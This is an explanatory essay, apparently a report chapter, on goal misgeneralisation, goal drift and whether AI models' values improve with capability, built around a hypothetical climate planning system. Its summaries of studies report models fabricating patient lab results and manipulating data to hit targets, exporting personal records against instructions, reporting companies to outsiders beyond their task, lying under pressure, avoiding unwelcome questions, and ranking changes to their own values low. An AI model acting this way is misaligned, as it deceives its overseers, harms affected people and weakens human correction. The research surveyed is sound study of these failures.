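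Those trials don't show what Claude wanted in the other 32,992. It might have cared about reward and seen no advantage in tampering. Turner acknowledges that researchers can't reliably test why an AI did something, and that a model that writes about getting "higher reward" may only mean doing well. In August, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents which had attacked an outside company seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how they were scored. Their ultimate goal is also uncertain, just as a student who studies the marking scheme may want a high mark for its own sake or may want to pass so that she can become a nurse.

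On Dung's account, the system circles in the video game because its goal is to get points, but on Turner's, it may have learned only to visit the places where points used to appear. Someone could test this by moving the points and seeing whether the system follows them.

Whether the planning system would have a profit goal at all depends on whether Dung or Turner is right. The company rewarded plans that clients bought. If Dung is right, the system's goal should be to sell plans. If Turner is right, its goal might be to produce whatever its successful plans had in common, such as firm deadlines and a chart on every page, and it would keep producing these after clients had tired of them.

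### Learning the wrong goal from the right score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still get around, but it used that ability for the wrong purpose. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training and competently pursues it in situations where it no longer matches what the developers intended.

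The developers rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted, but an agent that simply went to that location would have earned the same reward throughout training. The safety report treats this as a separate problem from misspecification, in which the goal people give a system is a poor stand-in for what they want. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers any better. A company that trains its planner on sales has misspecified its goal. Even if the company found a perfect measure of good planning, the planner could still learn a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

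One remedy is to train the system more on situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one game out of a thousand, an agent that always runs to the usual place loses only about 0.1% of its average score, so training that aims for the highest average will barely correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimise the agent's worst regret. Regret is the gap between the best expected score possible in a situation and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the coin in the unusual game loses the whole reward, so a method that looks for the worst case will find this failure.

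The paper shows mathematically that an agent can misgeneralise when it comes close to the highest average score, but not when it comes close to the lowest worst-case regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, although they didn't always find the ideal solution. They would be hard to apply to the planning system because nobody knows the best possible climate plan for Britain, whereas a computer can work out the best possible score in a small maze.

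Another complication is that developers often train a system on one thing and later retrain it on another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of this on agents in eight-by-eight mazes. Each agent had to find an object with a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross. It gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then retrained copies of them on a second object, for a total of 108 agents.

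They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted which one it reached first in 100 attempts. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that the agent had never met in training. An agent that had only ever looked for one object at a time might have wandered about at random. To see whether the choices made sense together, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used a simple formula:

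$$P(\text{A before B}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

Here *s_A* and *s_B* are the two scores, and σ again turns a number into a probability. If A scores one point higher than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice about 90% of the time. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although their training had not required them to have any.

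These preferences depended on more than the latest training objective. Shape mattered more to the agents than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they developed a much weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent that can already find red crosses can also find black ones by heading for crosses, so it has little need to learn about black.

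Brown and Young built a model with only a few adjustable quantities that could predict much of this from an agent's training history. It also worked for types of training history they hadn't used to build it. Unintended goals may therefore be easier to anticipate than the coin experiment suggests, at least in a small maze where the developers know which features to watch.

Suppose a company trained a planner to write fast, profitable plans and then retrained it to write fast, fair ones. If language models behaved like the maze agents, the planner could end up strongly favoring speed, giving only a little weight to fairness, and still giving some weight to profit. Language models are far more complicated than maze agents and get much richer feedback, so this is not a forecast, but developers can't assume that a new training objective cancels the old one.

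### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap between the training objective and the learned goal to be much wider in a superhuman AI. They argue for this partly by comparison with evolution, which didn't make most people want as many children as possible. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an online poll that asked people whether they would pay one dollar for a million of next year's children to each carry one of their chromosomes. People have 46 chromosomes, so this would spread their genes as much as having about 21,700 children. Only about 51% of more than 1,500 respondents accepted, and the figure fell to 30% when the price rose to $10,000.

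They advise against taking the poll very seriously. The offer came from a "shady superbeing", which may have put people off, and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers aren't typical of the public. Some who accepted may have hoped for a healthier next generation and not cared whose genes made it healthier.

Because of this comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares distrust the good behaviour of current chatbots. They think a chatbot's friendliness results from many different forces that happen to balance, and that the balance could shift if the system became more intelligent or gained more control over its surroundings. Similarly, human tastes developed where sugar was rare, and they now lead us to eat things our ancestors never encountered.

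Turner uses the same comparison but is much less gloomy. He takes it to show only that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a mind that wants it, so he doubts that AI systems will want reward. He also writes that aligning AI now seems far easier to him than it did in mid-2022. The comparison fits both outlooks because it shows that a system's goals can differ from what it was selected for, but not how much they will differ or whether people will like the goals that result.

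There are also reasons to think evolution is the wrong comparison for training. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* argues that the comparison doesn't help explain how people acquire their goals. Babies are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. If training is more like childhood than evolution, the outlook is better, because many children grow up to value at least some of what their parents tried to teach them.

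Developers can also test a system for the wrong goals and retrain it, which evolution couldn't do with people. And our distant ancestors couldn't have wanted to spread their genes, because they didn't know genes existed, whereas a language model has read a great deal about what its developers want before they start to reward it. That knowledge may not help much, though. People have known about genes for more than a century, and this hasn't made most of them want to spread theirs. As Dung argued about morality, a system can understand a goal without adopting it.

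### Uncomfortable plans from ordinary training

An unintended goal can be better than the intended one. If a company trained a planner on sales, the planner might come to care about solving clients' problems, as some salespeople do, because most of the plans that sold also worked. It would then recommend the restriction plan when that was better, whatever it cost the company.

A system with an unintended goal can also disregard people's comfort, and seriously harm them, without having overcome its training. Suppose the company trains its planner on cities with good bus services, and rewards plans that cut emissions and keep residents satisfied. In these cities, the plans that score best reduce car journeys, so the planner learns that as its goal. Then a rural county with hardly any buses asks it for help, and it recommends closing half the roads to private cars. If the county does so, an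 old man who depends on his neighbour for lifts can no longer get to the hospital.

The company had chosen a sensible training objective that included residents' satisfaction. The planner gives no weight to the old man's comfort because, in the cities it learned from, reducing car journeys never stopped anyone from getting to hospital. It hasn't concluded that the climate is more important than he is. A more intelligent planner with the same goal would close the roads more effectively and might justify the closures more persuasively.

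The county could test the planner by changing one fact in the request, so that all the county's cars are electric and run on clean power. Closing the roads would then prevent almost no emissions. A planner with the goal of cutting emissions would leave the roads open, but one that had learned to reduce car journeys would still propose closing them.

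## What do models do when an assigned goal conflicts with their trained values?

Suppose the company instructs the planning system to always recommend the fastest plan, and the fastest plan for a town's new heating network skips some of the safety checks. If training has given the system a strong preference for safe plans, that preference conflicts with its assigned goal of speed. Researchers have set up conflicts like this for existing models, and their experiments are the closest available tests of bias correction. They are inexact tests because the preference for speed or profit came from instructions, whereas bias correction is about a preference that came from training.

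### Coding agents told to put efficiency first

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, language models that write and edit a program's files with little supervision. In one test, the program handled payments. Before a sensitive operation such as a refund, the program could either ask a login service to check the user again or rely on an earlier check, which is faster but less secure. The agent's system prompt contained nearly 300 lines of instructions telling it to have the program rely on the earlier check.

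Each run had twelve steps in random order, and at each step the agent had to write another piece of the program. The researchers ran each condition ten times with each of three models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In some conditions, they also added comments to the code (notes programmers leave for one another) in which supposed colleagues and officials argued against the rule the agent had been given.

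By the ninth step, GPT-5 mini was breaking the efficiency rule in all ten runs that included comments. A separate model used as a judge put the rate of deliberate violations at zero at the start and 100% by the ninth step. The other two models tested hardly changed their behavior. Grok broke the rule at every step in one of its ten runs but followed it in the other nine.

To check whether GPT-5 mini was simply doing whatever the comments told it, Saebo and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, with a security rule in the instructions and comments in favour of speed. GPT-5 mini largely kept to the security rule, so it seems to have had a preference for security that the instructions hadn't given it. The comparison may not be perfectly fair, though, because a warning about regulators is more alarming than a complaint about a 150-millisecond delay. It would be hard to write two sets of comments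 that were equally persuasive.

The researchers tested two other pairs of values in the same way. One rule told agents to write test passwords directly into the program, which is convenient but insecure. Another told them to pass on customers' records without removing personal details, to make the data more useful for analysis. When the comments argued for security or privacy, GPT-5 mini and Haiku increasingly broke these rules. GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the data rule without comments to breaking it almost every time with them.

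Grok moved in the opposite direction on privacy. It was instructed to anonymise the records, but after reading comments about the value of complete data, it exported some of them with names and email addresses. It told the user it did this to preserve the data. Comments can also lead a model to give up a value most people would want it to keep. Saebo and colleagues warn that someone with access to the code could exploit this, for example by inventing a security problem to make an agent abandon a legitimate rule.

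Some of the apparent overrides were probably mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the password rule more and more often even when the code had no comments, but the judging model found no sign that they meant to. The instructions listed a different password for each of twelve parts of the program, and the agents may have lost track of them. The researchers' main measure was a program that searched the code for the passwords, and it couldn't detect whether an agent had forgotten one or left it out on purpose.

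### Managing a hedge fund for profit

An instruction to maximise profit is closer to the commercial biases discussed earlier. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage the investments of a fictional hedge fund. The instructions told them to maximise profit and completely ignore emissions. They had to choose between profitable stocks and low-emission ones, while messages from stakeholders complained about the harm the fund was doing to the environment. The researchers calculated how far a model had drifted from its goal at each step:

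$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here *B_goal* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *B_other* is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and *B_total* is the fund's total budget. If a model invests its whole budget and puts three quarters of it in profitable stocks, its drift is 0.25. A model that ignores its instructions and buys only low-emission stocks has a drift of 1.

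Over 30 steps, the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted towards low-emission stocks. The newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations. They included models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemini families, which had given some of the greenest household advice in Kunkel and colleagues' survey. One of them was GPT-5 mini, which had abandoned the efficiency rule in the coding test. Perhaps its training gave it a much stronger preference for security than for cutting emissions, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

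The researchers then gave newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps with the instruction to maximise profit still in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving money into low-emission stocks. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

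In a harder version, the fund had to cut its emissions for 32 steps before switching to profit. The newer models took control from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after it should have switched, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old low-emission ones. In a related test without a takeover, Qwen described two of its old stocks as a drag on returns but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. That looks more like poor fund management than concern for the environment.

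Unclear instructions also caused some of the drift. The researchers had added a sentence to the original instructions to specify that the whole budget, including old investments, should serve the goal. Without that sentence, GPT-5 mini struggled to recover from GPT-4o-mini's drift.

If a model drifted because it valued the environment, it should readily accept an instruction to cut emissions. Menon and colleagues tested something close to this by having each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changing its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been "doing the complete opposite of my mandate". So a model can drift because it continues the pattern of its earlier actions, whether those favored the environment or profit.

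A model can also abandon its assigned goal because someone asks it to. In another test, the instructions set a profit goal, and the user then asked for lower emissions without giving an environmental argument. Both versions of Gemini and the standard version of Claude usually did what the user asked. They had ignored 30 steps of complaints from stakeholders, so they were probably responding to the request rather than to concern about the climate.

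The most disturbing test simulated a hospital emergency room. The model's instructions were to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were, to protect the hospital's finances. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the model received warnings about deaths and possible prosecution. Most of the newer models still largely followed the instructions. The standard version of Gemini and the reasoning version of Claude were less consistent. A trained concern for patients may explain this, but the researchers measured only the order of the queue. The models may also have treated the patients as imaginary, since in some transcripts a model showed that it knew it was in a test.

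### Performance targets that override ethical rules

A model can also break ethical rules in its instructions to meet an assigned target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 40 tasks with such rules and a performance target that was hard to meet honestly. In one, the model had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as probable typing errors and replaced them with invented ones that met the eligibility requirement.

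Nine of the twelve models committed deliberate violations in at least 25% of their runs. Grok 4.20 did so in 63%, GPT-5.5 in 21%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. Other language models judged which runs contained violations, and they usually agreed, but no human checked their judgements.

The researchers also asked each model to assess its own runs afterwards. Of the eleven models that had broken rules, seven condemned at least 82% of their own violations. This doesn't show that they recognised the problem while they were working, because a model may notice misconduct more easily when asked to look for it. It does show that a model can have the knowledge needed to condemn an action and still take it, which fits Dung's distinction between knowing and caring. To correct its biases, a system needs a value that affects what it does.

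Whether models follow their trained values can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In two of the tasks, the models had to analyse experimental data and report whether the results passed a statistical test. They manipulated the data in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in under 5% when it was for a grant renewal.

### Weighing a goal against a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found a simple pattern in the choices of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, making 252 conflicts. The goals ranged from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. In each conflict, the model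 had to either do the harm to achieve the goal or refuse and fail at the goal.

First they had the model compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another. From these comparisons they calculated an importance score for each goal and a severity score for each harm, using the same kind of formula that Brown and Young used for the maze agents' preferences. They then used the scores to predict the model's choices in the conflicts:

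$$D \approx \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_H H$$

*D* measures how strongly the model favours doing the harm over refusing. It is positive when the model is more likely to do the harm, negative when it is more likely to refuse, and zero when the two are equally likely. *G* is the goal's importance and *H* is the harm's severity, each on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The other three numbers are constants the researchers fitted to the model's choices. The rule is additive because a more important goal raises *D* by the same amount however severe the harm is.

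For example, suppose α is 1 and both β values are 2 (these numbers are invented). The table shows *D* and the resulting probability that the model does the harm, σ(*D*).

| | Average harm (*H* = 0) | More severe harm (*H* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average goal (*G* = 0) | *D* = 1, probability 73% | *D* = −1, probability 27% |
| More important goal (*G* = 1) | *D* = 3, probability 95% | *D* = 1, probability 73% |

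Making the goal more important adds 2 to *D* in both columns. The probability rises by 22 percentage points for the average harm and 46 for the more severe one, because the probability for the average harm was already high and had less room to rise.

The rule explained 56% of the variation in *D* on conflicts the researchers had not used to fit it, compared with 23% for the goal's importance alone and 30% for the harm's severity alone. It did almost as well on conflicts involving a goal or harm they had left out of the fitting entirely. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised the 56% only to 59%. Fitting a separate effect for each goal and each harm instead raised it to 81%, so the model's reactions to particular goals and harms depend on more than their importance and severity scores.

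If a model followed the additive rule exactly, it would have no absolute prohibitions, and a sufficiently important goal could justify any harm. Some people refuse certain trade-offs whatever the benefit, so Jaipersaud and Creager checked whether the model gave special protection to whole categories of harm, such as deception or coercion. The category of harm made little difference. This should worry anyone who thinks a planning system must never deceive a minister, however much carbon the deception would save.

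The researchers tested only one model, now fairly old, and others might weigh goals and harms differently. This model's choices also depended on how it had to answer. In 94 of the conflicts, rewritten as short stories, it chose the harmful option 48% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence and 74% of the time when it had to issue a command to a computer system.

A low rate of harmful actions can reflect a lack of competence rather than good values. When the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, it did the harm in only 3% of runs, but in 84% it neither did the harm nor refused. A more capable agent would probably reach a decision more often, and it might choose the harm.

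### Is an override evidence of bias correction?

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) examines which part of training a value comes from when it overrides an assigned goal. The researchers gave agents the job of summarising and logging company documents, some of which contained evidence of serious wrongdoing. Some agents reported the wrongdoing to outsiders such as regulators or journalists, which was not part of the job. The researchers then repeated the test with versions of four of the models whose safety training had been weakened.

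| Model | Outside reporting, original | Outside reporting, safety training weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B | 43.4% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-Coder | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 18.4% |

In Gemma and Mistral, most of the outside reporting seems to have come from safety training. The other two models changed much less, and the modified versions may have differed from the originals in other ways. All four models are small. Some models also contacted outsiders about documents that contained no wrongdoing, though much less often.

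GPT-5 mini overrode its instructions in only 0.3% of runs in this test. Keluskar and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system-level instructions. Despite this training, GPT-5 mini abandoned the efficiency rule in the coding test, perhaps because the comments there built up over many steps.

These studies partly support bias correction, because they show that trained values can sometimes override an instruction to favour efficiency. They don't support goal replacement, because when GPT-5 mini dropped the efficiency rule, it acted on a preference for security that it probably had from the start, and nothing suggests that it had examined its final goals and chosen new ones. In other experiments, some models have acted to keep further training from changing their values, as the goal-preservation argument predicts.

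*CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning in language models, found that trained harm avoidance can override a moral ranking given in the prompt. A model that does this may look principled when it is only giving a trained response, without reflection.

The support for bias correction is also indirect. A value that can override an instruction might not be strong enough to override a habit learned in training. Researchers could test this by rewarding a coding agent for speed until it skipped the second login check without being told to, then adding the comments about security. If the agent started checking again, and kept doing so after the comments were removed, that would be much better evidence of bias correction.

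The coding study also tested only security and privacy, which developers have strong reasons to train into their models. Saebo and colleagues don't know whether agents would drift similarly over other values, such as making code readable. They acknowledge that their programs were small and their rules somewhat contrived. A planning system would face vaguer conflicts, such as whether halving emissions two years sooner is worth making it harder for people to visit their relatives. It may have no trained value strong enough to settle such a question.

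Even when models put their trained values ahead of the assigned goal, they didn't produce the kind of solution that people find uncomfortable. A second login check delays a payment by a fraction of a second, and removing names from customer records mainly inconveniences the company's analysts. Much of the public would approve of reporting a company to a regulator, though its managers would find it uncomfortable. If the planning system put safety and privacy ahead of an instruction to be fast, it might well reject the restriction plan, because that plan would require the government to record everyone's journeys.

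## Do models' values improve as the models become more capable?

These experiments show how some current models behave, but they don't show whether more capable models behave better. If greater intelligence made each generation of models behave a little better than the last, we would have some reason to expect a very intelligent model to behave very well.

"Better values" can mean several things. Suppose a council asks the planning system whether to run a power line across a family's farm. A more capable version might know more of the moral arguments about taking private land. It might more often give the answer most people would give. It might be more consistent, so that if it would spare the farm rather than save £2 million, it would also do so rather than save £1 million. Or it might behave better, for example by telling the council about a route that avoids the farm but earns the company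 less. Only better conduct would support the hope that a more capable AI would overcome its training's bias toward profit. Dung argued that moral knowledge isn't enough. Agreement and consistency aren't enough either, because a fraudster can agree with the public about what fraud is and still steal consistently.

### Moral arguments

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six well-known dilemmas, such as the trolley problem. Other language models then sorted more than 600 answers using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning. At stages 1 and 2, people want to avoid punishment or get something for themselves. At stages 3 and 4 they follow other people's expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 they appeal to abstract principles such as human rights. About half of people reason mainly at stage 4 and about a fifth at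 stages 5 and 6, but 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6.

Larger models scored somewhat higher, but all 13 averages fell between 5 and 6. Even Ministral 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17, which is higher than most adults score. Kasat and colleagues think that post-training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning rather than moral wisdom, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

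The researchers' best evidence is that some models' choices don't match their reasons. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often gave high-minded justifications for choices the researchers considered typical of a lower stage. Most models' reasons and choices went together, though, and the mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two very large models trained to reason at length. So the mismatch may shrink as models improve.

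Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice in a dilemma with reasons from almost any stage, so it is debatable whether a choice has a stage at all. This is a weakness in the evidence. The researchers also acknowledge that the judging models, which had similar training, may rate talk of principles too highly.

A model's stated reasons may also not be what led to its choice, because the kind of reason can depend on whether the model gives it before or after choosing. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) gave models 640 problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The models leaned towards duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, but towards consequences, such as the number of lives saved, when they chose first and explained afterwards.

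More capable models did not favour arguments from numbers or from duties overall, but they distinguished more sharply between cases. They relied more on numbers when one group was larger and more on duties when the groups were the same size. This looks like a real improvement in applying moral arguments, though that is different from behaving well.

### Agreement with ordinary people

The car problems come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with the human answers. He calculated how strongly nine factors, such as age, social status and whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, affected whom each model saved. He then combined the differences between these nine numbers and the human averages into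 a single distance, *D*. It tended to fall as the model's size, *S*, increased:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model with ten times as many parameters has a distance about 21% smaller (10<sup>−0.10</sup> ≈ 0.79), so halving the distance would take roughly a thousand times as many parameters. Models that reason at length were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models. Size explained only half of the variation, and the sizes of the commercial models are estimates.

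This is movement towards ordinary human judgement, not beyond it. If the public slightly prefers saving an executive to saving a homeless man, a model scores better by sharing that preference than by treating the two equally. A system that had surpassed human morality would move away from the average human judgement, and this measure couldn't distinguish it from one that had become worse.

The average is also not everyone's. Takemoto notes that most of the participants came from Western countries, so a model could get closer to this average while moving away from what people elsewhere think. And if a planning system moved closer to average opinion about flying and driving, its advice would probably become more comfortable. (Kunkel and colleagues found no such trend with size in environmental attitudes.)

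### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The Moral Machine covers only car accidents. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's preferences across a wide range of subjects are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because models don't always choose the same way.

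They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated the utility of an outcome as varying from one answer to the next along a bell curve. If outcome *x* has average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and variance *v*<sub>x</sub>, which measures how much its utility varies, then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

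The model is more likely to choose *x* the further *x*'s average utility is above *y*'s. The more the utilities vary, the closer the probability is to 50%. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%.

Suppose a model's average utility is 2 for free buses, 1 for a new park and 0 for a wider road, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the denominator is always 1. The model should choose the buses over the park and the park over the road 84% of the time each, and the buses over the road 98% of the time. If it usually chose the road over the buses but kept its other two preferences, its preferences would be circular and no utilities could explain them. So the researchers could measure a model's coherence by fitting utilities to some of its choices and checking how well they predicted the others.

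Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a circular preference, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Models' utilities also became more alike as the models got larger.

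A model's preferences can be coherent and still be terrible. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's. More encouragingly, larger models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion.

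Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rank changes to their own values, by adding outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would be reversed in the future. The larger the model, the more consistently it ranked bigger reversals below smaller ones. This fits the goal-preservation argument and counts against the idea that more capable models become more open to replacing their goals. But the models only chose between descriptions of outcomes, and the researchers say the results don't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

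### Are more capable models really more consistent?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think this method makes models look more coherent than they are. Someone who prefers a decent bicycle to a piano should also prefer an excellent bicycle to the piano. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika's list, wrote three worse and three better versions of each, and kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders" after checking them. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

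As the steps get better, a model should never become less likely to choose them over the same unrelated outcome. The researchers tested ten models, six of them with reasoning both on and off, and counted how often each of the 16 configurations followed this rule across the whole ladder. The average was about 60%, although the models nearly always recognised the better of two steps when they compared them directly. The results for the six models tested both ways are below.

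| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and Llama-3.1-8B, an old and small model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Reasoning improved the scores of five of the six models but lowered GLM-4.5's.

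The rule is an odd measure of coherence because a model can pass by always rejecting the bicycle, since it never becomes less likely to choose it as the bicycle improves, while a model that responds to every improvement fails if it dips by a single answer in twenty. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its choices changed very little from step to step, so part of its score may come from ignoring the improvements. With only ten models, three of them from the GPT-5.4 family, the study can't rule out a link between capability and coherence, but it does show that Mazeika and colleagues' result doesn't automatically carry over to a different test.

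A larger study supports the findings of Mazeika and colleagues. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks, such as two questions to answer, and then do the one they chose, so that the choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. The link between capability and circular preferences was clear for questions, but for professional tasks it largely disappeared when the researchers left out models that tended to choose an option by its position.

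These findings are compatible, because a capable model may rank a fixed list of items quite consistently and still react oddly when someone changes one of them. The ladder test is probably more relevant to a planning system, because a government will constantly revise its plans and ask the system again.

A model's consistency also depends on its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kind of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across these tasks, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would move GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten American lives per Japanese life to about four or about 25. In a separate test of attitudes to countries,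 Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed its choices the most between contexts, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, changed them the least.

### From preferences to conduct

If fitted utilities were like human goals, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, whose utilities predicted 94% of choices not used to fit them. They asked each model to write competition entries, which included essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from near the top or bottom of that model's own ranking.

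Judge models that didn't know about the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when they were asked directly to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. So a strong trained aversion to harm seems to affect what models do, as GPT-5 mini's preference for security did, but much of a fitted utility function may describe only how a model answers questions about preferences.

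Several studies that measure conduct more directly don't show it improving reliably with capability. Li and colleagues gave agents targets that were hard to meet honestly, and compared smaller and larger models from the same family. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model broke the rules in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had behaved acceptably. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model behaved acceptably in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one had not, and got worse in only 1.2%. The researchers suggest that greater capability amplifies whatever already dominates a model's plan. If the plan centers on the target, a more capable model cheats in cleverer ways, and if the plan recognizes the ethical problem, a more capable model is better at acting on it. Two pairs of models are too few to establish this, but we would expect it if greater intelligence made models better at pursuing whichever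 values training had made dominant.

The gap between what models know and how they behave is clearer in tests of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared what models said under pressure to lie with what they said when simply asked for the facts. Models trained with more computing power tended to get more facts right but to be less honest under pressure, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computing power and honesty. None was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer training may have made models more honest. If so, developers' work on honesty is at least as likely to be the reason as greater intelligence.

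Wang and colleagues found that when models could choose between two questions, all 20 tended to avoid the one whose honest answer the user probably wouldn't like. The average effect was strong enough that a model would pass over such a question for an otherwise similar one about 86% of the time. The researchers call this "covert sycophancy", because a model that no longer flatters people may still avoid bad news.

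The name may be too harsh. People given a free choice would probably avoid these questions too, and the researchers had no human results for comparison. A model that prefers another question may still answer the unwelcome one honestly when it has to. But an agent can often choose what to investigate or raise. A planner with this tendency might spend a week on heat pumps and never consider flight rationing. The most capable models in the study also had this tendency.

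### Why models resemble one another

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar values. This could be a sign of moral progress if the models reached those values independently, since separate investigations that reach the same conclusion are some evidence for it. But the models may agree only because they were trained on similar data.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' values converge because developers train them on overlapping collections of text. Larger models learn these texts more thoroughly, so they should resemble one another more. The study didn't test this explanation, but research on other kinds of similarity supports it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different companies often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced this similarity to the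 first stage of training, in which models learn to continue text. They could produce it with prompts alone in models that had gone through only this stage. In their experiments, post-training could reveal and amplify the similarity but did not introduce it.

Models can also agree with one another and be wrong. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) had models rate transcripts of school lessons. The models' ratings matched each other much more closely than they matched human experts' ratings. The models also tended to rate a lesson as uniformly good or bad, while the experts distinguished between different teaching skills. A school that asked five chatbots about a teacher might mistake something close to a single opinion for five independent ones.

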